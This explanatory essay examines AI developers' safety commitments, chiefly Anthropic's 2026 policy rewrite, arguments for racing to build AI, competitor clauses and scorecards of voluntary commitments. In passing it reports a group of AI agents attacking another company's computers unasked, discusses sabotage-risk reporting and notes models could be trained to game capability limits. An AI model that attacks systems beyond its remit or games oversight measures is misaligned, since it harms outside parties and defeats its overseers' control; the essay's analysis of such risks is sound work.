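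It is harder to establish who lost by relying on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment, but he thinks it was meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such commitments work in practice. Karnofsky has said he is surprised by how few specific accounts he has seen of who promised what to whom, and who made important plans as a result.

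Even if Anthropic's policy was not a promise, the company owed people a timely warning that it might change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say the company gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it. According to Thomas, staff were already discussing something like the new approach in January 2025. But when Anthropic revised the policy that May, it still committed to pausing training of models for which it lacked the required security. The public learned of the rewrite in February 2026, more than a year after the discussions began. A company needn't publish every draft, but Anthropic could have said it was reconsidering its best-known commitment.

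Anthropic announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the policy. Mowshowitz gives it credit for that on thezvi, since the alternative was to change the rule just before a release that would have violated it. He also thinks Anthropic should now say "intending" instead of "committed". That goes too far for parts of the new policy. The pledge to publish a risk report every three to six months is definite, and anyone can check whether Anthropic has kept it.

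### What the rewrite lost and gained

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. The removal of the pause commitment troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because of the footnote about rivals. They still count it as a loss. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have brought Anthropic public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it calls the danger unacceptable in a risk report but defends the release anyway.

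They also note that the starting point has reversed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were less careful. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is most of the time, because Anthropic then keeps the safeguards it started with.

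One of the requirements Anthropic dropped was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although the threshold didn't require one, because it had committed to doing so when it released the previous model.

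Williams and Freund single out two of the gains, the risk reports and the Roadmap. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and they explain why the company decided to go ahead, which no other frontier developer does in a structured way. The Roadmap makes Anthropic's progress easier to follow. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Launching a project is fairly easy, and Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

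Williams and Freund see three things Anthropic could have done:

1. It could have kept the pause commitment and obeyed it, and so fallen behind.
2. It could have kept the commitment and used the footnote to escape it, which would have given it a motive to understate how much risk its own models added.
3. It could have dropped the commitment openly and offered something else in return.

Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. I think Anthropic could have been honest and still offered more in return. They themselves suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or required the board to approve the release of very capable models, and neither would have been much of a burden.

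### Why bind yourself in advance?

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew his wishes would change when he heard the Sirens sing. Economists call this time inconsistency, which occurs when today's best plan includes an act that will no longer look best when the time comes.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in 1977. A government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once people have built the houses, protecting them is the better choice. People expect this, so they ignore the announcement and build. The government would do better if it could make itself unable to pay for the defences.

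An AI company faces a similar problem with safeguards that take years to build. Let I be the cost of building them now, P the cost of pausing later if they aren't ready, and R the cost of revising the policy to avoid the pause. A company that reaches the threshold unprepared will choose whichever is cheaper, pausing or revising. The policy therefore gives it a financial reason to prepare only if

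I < min(P, R).

Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million and a pause would cost $1 billion. If revising the policy would cost the company $2 billion in lost trust, it will build the safeguards, because it would otherwise have to pause. If revising would cost only $50 million in bad publicity, it saves money by doing nothing now and changing the policy later. If it can revise the policy for free, the commitment has no effect. A company that cares about safety may build the safeguards anyway, but not because of the commitment.

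This helps to explain why Anthropic's policy worked in one case and not in another. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that it could put the level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Breaking its word would presumably have hurt it more. But the higher levels seemed to require security against the best-equipped state hackers, and Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, calls the most demanding standard of this kind "currently not possible". A commitment can't encourage a company to prepare when no feasible amount of preparation is enough, so the company can only pause development or revise the commitment.

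Karnofsky's main argument against rigid commitments is that a company may commit itself to the wrong action. Anthropic had to guess years in advance which abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards would help. Rigid commitments can also distort the evidence. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means a ruinous pause, the company's staff will hope to find that it hasn't. This is a serious problem when the company does its own measuring, but less so when outsiders do it.

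This argument is strongest when a company changes a policy because it has learned something. Anthropic learned that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies didn't clearly show that the risk was high. Rewriting the thresholds in response would improve the commitment while still binding the company.

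Pressure from rivals is different, because the commitment was meant to resist it. Anthropic could foresee this pressure in 2023, and warned in its first policy against a "race to the bottom". It now says it recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and hoped governments would help by then. If so, it knew when it committed to pause that it might have to. As Ó hÉigeartaigh puts it, the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are bad.

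Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and describes the process as long and laborious. He wants future revisions to be easier than this one but still somewhat difficult, and he would like people to judge each change on its merits rather than presume that loosening is bad. Mowshowitz objects that the anger was the enforcement mechanism. In terms of the formula, Karnofsky is asking the public to lower R, which would make it easier for a company to change any rule, whether it is repairing a bad one or escaping a good one.

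### Who can change a safety policy?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them. The company must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust cannot veto the changes. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic committed to publishing changes before they took effect. Under version 3.4, it may publish them on the day they take effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

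OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reserve the right to change their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind called its first framework, in May 2024, exploratory and expected it to evolve. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

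Google DeepMind said roughly the same thing a year before Anthropic rewrote its policy, but drew far less anger because it had never given such a strong assurance. Judging companies only by how many promises they break would favour those that promise least. Anthropic's original commitment did some good while it lasted by producing better filters and encouraging other companies to publish their own frameworks.

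A company could keep more of that value by letting stricter rules take effect at once but requiring weaker ones to be published six months in advance or approved by a body like the Trust. It could make an exception for emergencies, as Anthropic did in 2023. A six-month delay would have given employees, trustees and governments until August 2026 to object, resign or legislate before the commitment to pause lapsed.

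## Is it responsible to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely?

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because it thought a lone pause would do no good. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he helped found the company because he believed AI would be less dangerous with Anthropic in the industry than without it.

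The argument has five steps:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. They will build it less safely than we would.
3. If we take part, the overall risk will be lower than if we stay out.
4. It is responsible to do whatever makes the overall risk lower.
5. So it is responsible for us to take part.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Careless companies don't close down when a careful one opens, so the careful one might only add its own risk to theirs. The fourth step is a moral claim, and a company could accept the first three and still reject it.

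The second step is suspiciously easy to believe. At most one company can be the safest, yet Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, complains in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that each American company says it must get there first because nobody else would use the technology morally.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry but no job, and he has poor health and small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague replies that the research will continue without him, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue it with more zeal. Worry about the other chemist's zeal is part of the colleague's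 reason for recommending George.

If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. Bernard Williams thought this was the wrong answer, because each of us is more responsible for what we do than for what we fail to stop other people doing. He called it an attack on George's integrity to make him abandon his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful, since his life would no longer really be his own.

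One objection is that George keeps his hands clean at the expense of the people the weapons will kill. Bernard Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. Williams thought the visitor should probably do it. So although George's convictions count for a lot, they might not be enough if the zealous chemist were likely to invent something that killed a million people.

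Even people who think George should take the job have reason to doubt the AI company's version of the argument. George would keep the zealot out by filling the laboratory's only vacancy, but a new AI company doesn't take anyone's place. George would also help by working slowly, whereas Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His company would have to lead in building the technology before others would listen to it about safety.

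### Adding up the risk

Suppose that if a careful company stays out, its rivals have a 10% chance between them of causing a catastrophe. If it joins, it brings a 3% risk of its own, but its example and its research make the rivals safer. For simplicity, treat the risks as independent, so that one company's failure makes another's no more or less likely. If s is the newcomer's risk and r is the rivals' risk after it joins, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

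1 − (1 − s) × (1 − r).

| What the careful company does | Its own risk | Rivals' risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | None | 10% | 10% |
| Joins and makes its rivals much safer | 3% | 6% | 8.8% |
| Joins but also speeds up the race, so its rivals become only slightly safer | 3% | 9% | 11.7% |

In the last row, the newcomer poses about a third as much risk as its rivals combined and has made them slightly safer, yet the total risk is higher than if it had stayed out. To break even, it would have to reduce its rivals' combined risk to about 7.2%, a cut of more than a quarter, even though it doesn't control those companies.

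The total risk is lower if the company replaces a rival, as George would. If the 10% came from two rivals with a risk of about 5.1% each, and the newcomer drove one out of business, the total would fall to 8%, even if the surviving rival learned nothing about safety.

The risks aren't really independent, because companies use similar methods and the same hidden flaw could turn up in all their models. In the extreme case, the newcomer's model would fail only when a rival's would have failed anyway. It would then add nothing to the total risk, and even the last row would come to 9%. But the table also assumes that the newcomer makes its rivals safer, which favors the newcomer. If the rivals instead rushed to keep up and their risk rose to 11%, the total would be 13.7% with independent risks.

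The reasoning also goes wrong when everyone uses it. If five companies each pose an independent 3% risk, the total risk is 14.1%. Each company can correctly say that the other four would still pose an 11.5% risk without it, so leaving would cut the total by less than three percentage points. It may add that the other four would get worse without its good influence. If all five act on this argument, none of them leaves and the total risk stays at 14.1%.

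Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. At first, each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The bandits grow uneasy, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has made no difference to anyone, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that we have to count our share of a harm even when it is too small to notice.

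If a dozen companies each bring dangerous AI forward by a month, people working on safety lose a year. On Glover's principle, each company is responsible for the month it took away, even if it thinks a month hardly matters.

This doesn't fully answer George's colleague. If one bandit stays at home and a replacement takes his beans, the villagers are no better off. Glover accepted that "someone else will do it" can sometimes be a good excuse, provided we also count side effects such as the example we set. But the excuse works only if the replacement does about as much harm. If a leading AI company closed, its researchers and customers would probably go to its rivals, though not all of them and not at once, so the excuse only partly applies.

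### Does a careful company make its rivals safer?

Amodei calls the good influence of a careful company a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread through the industry because companies compete for staff, customers and favourable coverage. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques, and its risk reports give the public more information.

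This is Amodei's own account of his strategy, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. But the account has some support, since other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. The same influence could also weaken safety, because rivals may copy Anthropic when it loosens a rule.

A careful company can also make the race faster. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on thezvi, discusses a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. The list includes an in-house chip team, $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with his own list, which included delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology requests very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The post accepts that these choices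 cost Anthropic a great deal.

Both lists may be accurate. Amodei's is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, which helps in estimating its own risk. But the total risk depends much more on what happens to the rivals, and neither list measures that. Someone who thinks Anthropic has made the whole industry more careful will favor something like the second row of the table, and someone who thinks it has mostly made OpenAI hurry will favor the third.

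### What do you owe when others don't do their share?

A company might also complain that it's unfair to expect it to be careful when others aren't. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argues that nobody has to do more to help others than they would have to do if everyone did their part. Suppose ten rich families could end a famine by giving £1,000 each, and nine of them refuse. On Murphy's view, the tenth family still owes £1,000, but not £10,000.

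If every frontier developer paused for six months, each would lose some time but keep its position relative to the others. A company that paused alone would also fall behind its competitors. Since it would lose much more than in a joint pause, pausing alone seems to be more than its share on Murphy's reasoning.

But Murphy was writing about the duty to help people, which is different from the duty not to harm them. If my neighbours pour waste into a river, I don't have to clean up after them, but I still shouldn't pour in mine. An AI company that does safety research for the whole industry is helping, so it can reasonably stop at its fair share. Its duty to hold back a dangerous model of its own is a duty not to harm, and its rivals' bad behaviour doesn't excuse it from that.

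The company can still say that its model prevents more harm than it causes, as in the second row of the table. That might be a good defence, but it is no longer an appeal to fairness, and the company would have to show that the numbers are right.

### Why careful companies cut corners

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products even if they care only about profit. Customers avoid dangerous products, victims sue, and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and even the developer may not know. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

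Competition then makes things worse if being first is valuable enough. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, and the others cut theirs to keep up. They end up in roughly the same positions, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom in the same way. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept.

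This has been called a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. A made-up example, using numbers for what one company expects to gain, shows when cooperation becomes rational.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | a = 8 | b = 0 |
| Company cuts corners | c = 10 | d = 2 |

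If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, it is rational for the company to be careful too when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With these numbers, the left side is 8p and the right side is 8p + 2, so the company should cut corners however much it trusts its rival. The rival reasons the same way, so both cut corners and each gets 2 instead of the 8 it would have gotten if neither had.

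Now suppose that outside inspectors catch most cheats, so that cutting corners against a careful rival is worth only 6. Being careful is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. If being careful alone also hurts the company less, so that b rises from 0 to 1, a one-in-three chance that the rival will be careful is enough.

These changes illustrate three of the five factors Askell and colleagues identify: trust in the other side, a smaller gain from betraying it, and a smaller loss from being betrayed. The other two are a larger gain from mutual care and a worse outcome when everybody cuts corners. The last can matter a great deal. If inspectors have reduced c to 6 and both companies come to value a reckless race at nothing (d = 0), being careful is the better choice at any level of trust above zero.

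Something like this may have happened in 2026. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable group might be able to take over the whole internet. According to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal within 48 hours.

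Askell and colleagues point out that when one company visibly trusts another less, the other has reason to trust it less in return. Thezvi similarly complains that Anthropic made future coordination between the companies harder by breaking promises in its 2026 rewrite. Anthropic had told rivals what it would do by committing to pause, and they now have less reason to believe its next commitment.

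The model leaves a lot out, as the 2019 paper admits. Companies can be more or less careful, and they may cut corners without realising it. It may also be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. But real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier, because a company that cheats one year can expect its rivals to retaliate the next.

### Clauses that raise the bar and clauses that lower it

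A competitor clause makes a safeguard depend on what other developers do. How the clause is written matters, because it can commit a company to being careful if its competitors are, or allow it to be careless if they are.

| Company | What sets the clause off | What the company may or must do | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, while the lead lasts | Raises the bar |
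| Anthropic, 2026 | Every rival at that level can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can | Raises the bar |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A rival adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Raises the bar a little |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Reduce its own requirements after announcing the change | Lowers the bar |
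| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Decline to adopt its own | Lowers the bar |
| Meta, 2025 | Tools that already exist make the same catastrophe possible | Treat its model as below the most serious danger threshold | Lowers the bar |

OpenAI limits its clause more than Google DeepMind does. Besides checking that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, OpenAI said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If two companies both did that, they couldn't push each other into dropping their safeguards entirely. Google DeepMind justifies its clause by arguing that one company's precautions do society much less good if other companies don't take them. This is often true of security, because a thief who wants a dangerous model will steal the least protected one.

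Meta builds the comparison with other developers into its threshold. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a rival has already released a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, so every such release makes Meta's threshold harder to cross. A rival's careless release doesn't change OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI measures danger against the tools available in 2021.

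Anthropic's clauses take the better approach, but the first two no longer apply if even one careless company is close to the frontier, which is the situation people worry about. In that case, Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer, but it doesn't have to.

The second clause has another weakness. If every company promises to make a strong case for safety once all the others have made theirs, nobody has to go first, and they could all keep the promise forever without doing anything. A clause like this works only if at least one company acts before it knows what the others will do, as Anthropic did when it published the first safety framework.

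Anthropic also has rules for arguments based on marginal risk, the risk its own models add to everyone else's. If it relies on such an argument to go ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how this affected its decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to say when a model is significantly dangerous in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. These are good rules because they keep the total risk visible even when the marginal risk is small.

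The difficulty lies in Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis, which compares the risks from its systems with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the five-company example, each company would treat the 11.5% risk from the other four as unavoidable. But those four could avoid it by stopping. The risk seems unavoidable to each company only because that company takes the others' decisions as given.

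### Should people who worry about AI work on it?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with the words "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff understood them well but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

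Two senior Anthropic researchers backed up parts of this. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Coxon and Anthropic may be using "responsible" differently. Askell and colleagues say a company develops a system responsibly if most people would consider the risk tolerable and the evidence for the risk estimate acceptable. Few people would tolerate an 8.8% chance of catastrophe. The careful company in the table's second row has made the world safer, but it is taking part in something that isn't responsible by this definition. It could fairly call itself more responsible than its rivals, but calling itself responsible without that comparison would mislead people.

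In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames the situation more than the company. He thinks that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and that luck is part of why Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He left for METR, which tests companies' models from outside.

In October Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He granted that they have real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of shipping the next model. He also has a stake in their leaving, because he wants to recruit them to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. After Anthropic's stock market flotation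 made many of its staff rich, he told CBS News that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares most of Bengio's fears but joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thinks that advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan. In his view, a wiser world wouldn't let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence yet, and the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else would do it anyway. Even so, he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a frontier company can do things outsiders can't, such as studying the most advanced models and giving credible warnings about them.

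Carlsmith tests this argument by imagining the AI industry without Anthropic, and that industry seems worse to him. He notes that the comparison may be misleading because it also depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If its safety researchers had spent those years at universities, in government or at OpenAI, they might have done as much good there.

He also considers the reply that Anthropic should follow whatever policy it wants every developer to follow, which would mean stopping. He answers that some developers intend to race whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't influence them. That is fair about those developers, but it doesn't apply to the ones that would slow down if they trusted Anthropic to do the same.

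Carlsmith doesn't think his choice depends on whether Anthropic does good overall, since one person can do good work inside a harmful organisation. George's case fits Carlsmith better than it fits a company, because if one safety researcher turns down a job, somebody else will probably take it and may be less worried about the risks. Bengio's call is different, because a company that lost hundreds of its best researchers in a month couldn't easily replace them. But if only the most worried staff answered it, each company might carry on with the same plans and less careful people.

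Employees can act together, an option George didn't have. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 people at the frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. None of them had to resign to sign it, and a replacement could not have signed for them.

### Changing the circumstances

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading advocate of halting the AI race, thinks a company that says it builds dangerous AI only because others would build it less safely must do all it can to change that situation. Similarly, a factory owner who says he has to pollute because cleaner factories go bankrupt should be the first to ask for a law against pollution. If he lobbies against the law, we can conclude that he didn't mind polluting.

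Anthropic meets part of this demand. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with an employee's access), and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as wanting regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But Anthropic also circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden a good deal of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* judges that passing that bill would not have been clearly better than passing nothing.

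Amodei doesn't want to wait for Congress. His September plan has three stages: each company admits embedded evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first stage on its own. This was a sensible start because, in terms of the earlier table, evaluators raise trust and reduce the gain from cheating. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

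At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. The Next Web reported that the measure they suggested was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

Kaplan replied within the week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company could then stay under the limit while making its model much better at tasks such as breaking into computers.

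Kaplan's objection could defeat the proposal, since an agreement makes cheating less attractive only if the other side can detect it. The New Indian Express makes a similar point about Amodei's plan. He takes as his model the Cold War treaties, which limited missiles that satellites could count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions. Still, Kaplan objected to the proposed measure, not to having limits, and by publishing Anthropic's figures he gave OpenAI some reason to think Anthropic would cooperate.

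Antitrust law is also an obstacle for the companies, because it forbids competitors to collude at their customers' expense, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can look like collusion. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and his plan involves an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

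Askell and colleagues note that companies can agree not to compete on safety while still competing on research. Companies can share a test for biological weapons, or warn each other about a new way to defeat filters, without restricting competition on research. An agreement to limit the speed of research would restrict it, so such an agreement is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

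Critics also suspect that a speed limit would benefit the companies proposing it. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would protect Anthropic from start-ups that can't afford to comply. A limit that froze every company's position would also help the leader most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

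These critics have found a conflict of interest, but a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make everyone safer. The conflict is a good reason for someone else to set the limit. If Congress set it, companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with competitors, which would largely remove the antitrust problem. Congress could also exempt developers too small to pose a catastrophic risk. Anthropic could no longer cite OpenAI as a reason to keep building, though it could still cite developers in China, since an American law wouldn't bind them.

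## How far does companies' conduct match what they said they would do?

Until Congress passes such a law, many of the limits on frontier developers are voluntary, and outsiders have to judge from the companies' conduct how much those limits constrain them. The oldest large set dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

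The signatories promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard model weights against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Breaking these promises carried no penalty, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

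### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model, and applied each to all 16 companies. Two team members made all 480 judgements separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

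On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon both scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. xAI never signed, so it has no score.

A zero on an indicator means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have met the other seven without publishing evidence.

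How much a zero should worry us depends on how often companies that keep the commitment publish evidence of it. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of running an insider-threat programme. If companies with a programme publish evidence of it half the time, and companies without one never do, then finding nothing lowers that chance to 33%. If companies with a programme publish evidence only a fifth of the time, because they don't want to help thieves, the chance falls only to 44%.

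This matters most for the security of model weights, where companies did worst. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 23% in their results. The figures differ because their score table gives Palantir, a data analysis company, all three points, while their text lists it among the 11 companies with none. Both averages are low. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, but at least one company met each indicator in this group, so complete silence isn't necessary.

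Some of the points are also worth less than they seem. Companies averaged 92% on labelling audio and images, partly because those that make neither got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation. Anthropic got the point for its insider programme, but the following May it excluded theft by many of its own staff from what its security standard was meant to stop.

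The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies may have kept their promises without changing what they did.

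### Why the scorecards disagree

Anthropic scores well below 80% on other scorecards. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's 65 criteria to twelve frameworks. Anthropic came first with only 34%, and the median was 18%. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, a framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice.

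The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to keep control of far more capable AI.

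| Scorecard | What it compares the company with | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The company's own promises to the White House | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Risk management in other dangerous industries | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Good practice, in the judgement of seven experts | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

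Only Wang and colleagues measure whether companies did what they said they would do. A company could fully follow a weak framework and still get a low rating from SaferAI. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that kept all its promises could still lose marks for not endorsing the statement.

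SaferAI's ratings are still relevant to conduct, because a company can hardly break a commitment with no definite content. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so the industry's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

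All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and this was the first time xAI didn't. Anthropic's lead is partly due to its openness, which is good in itself but doesn't prove that its models are safer.

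### What became of the Seoul commitments?

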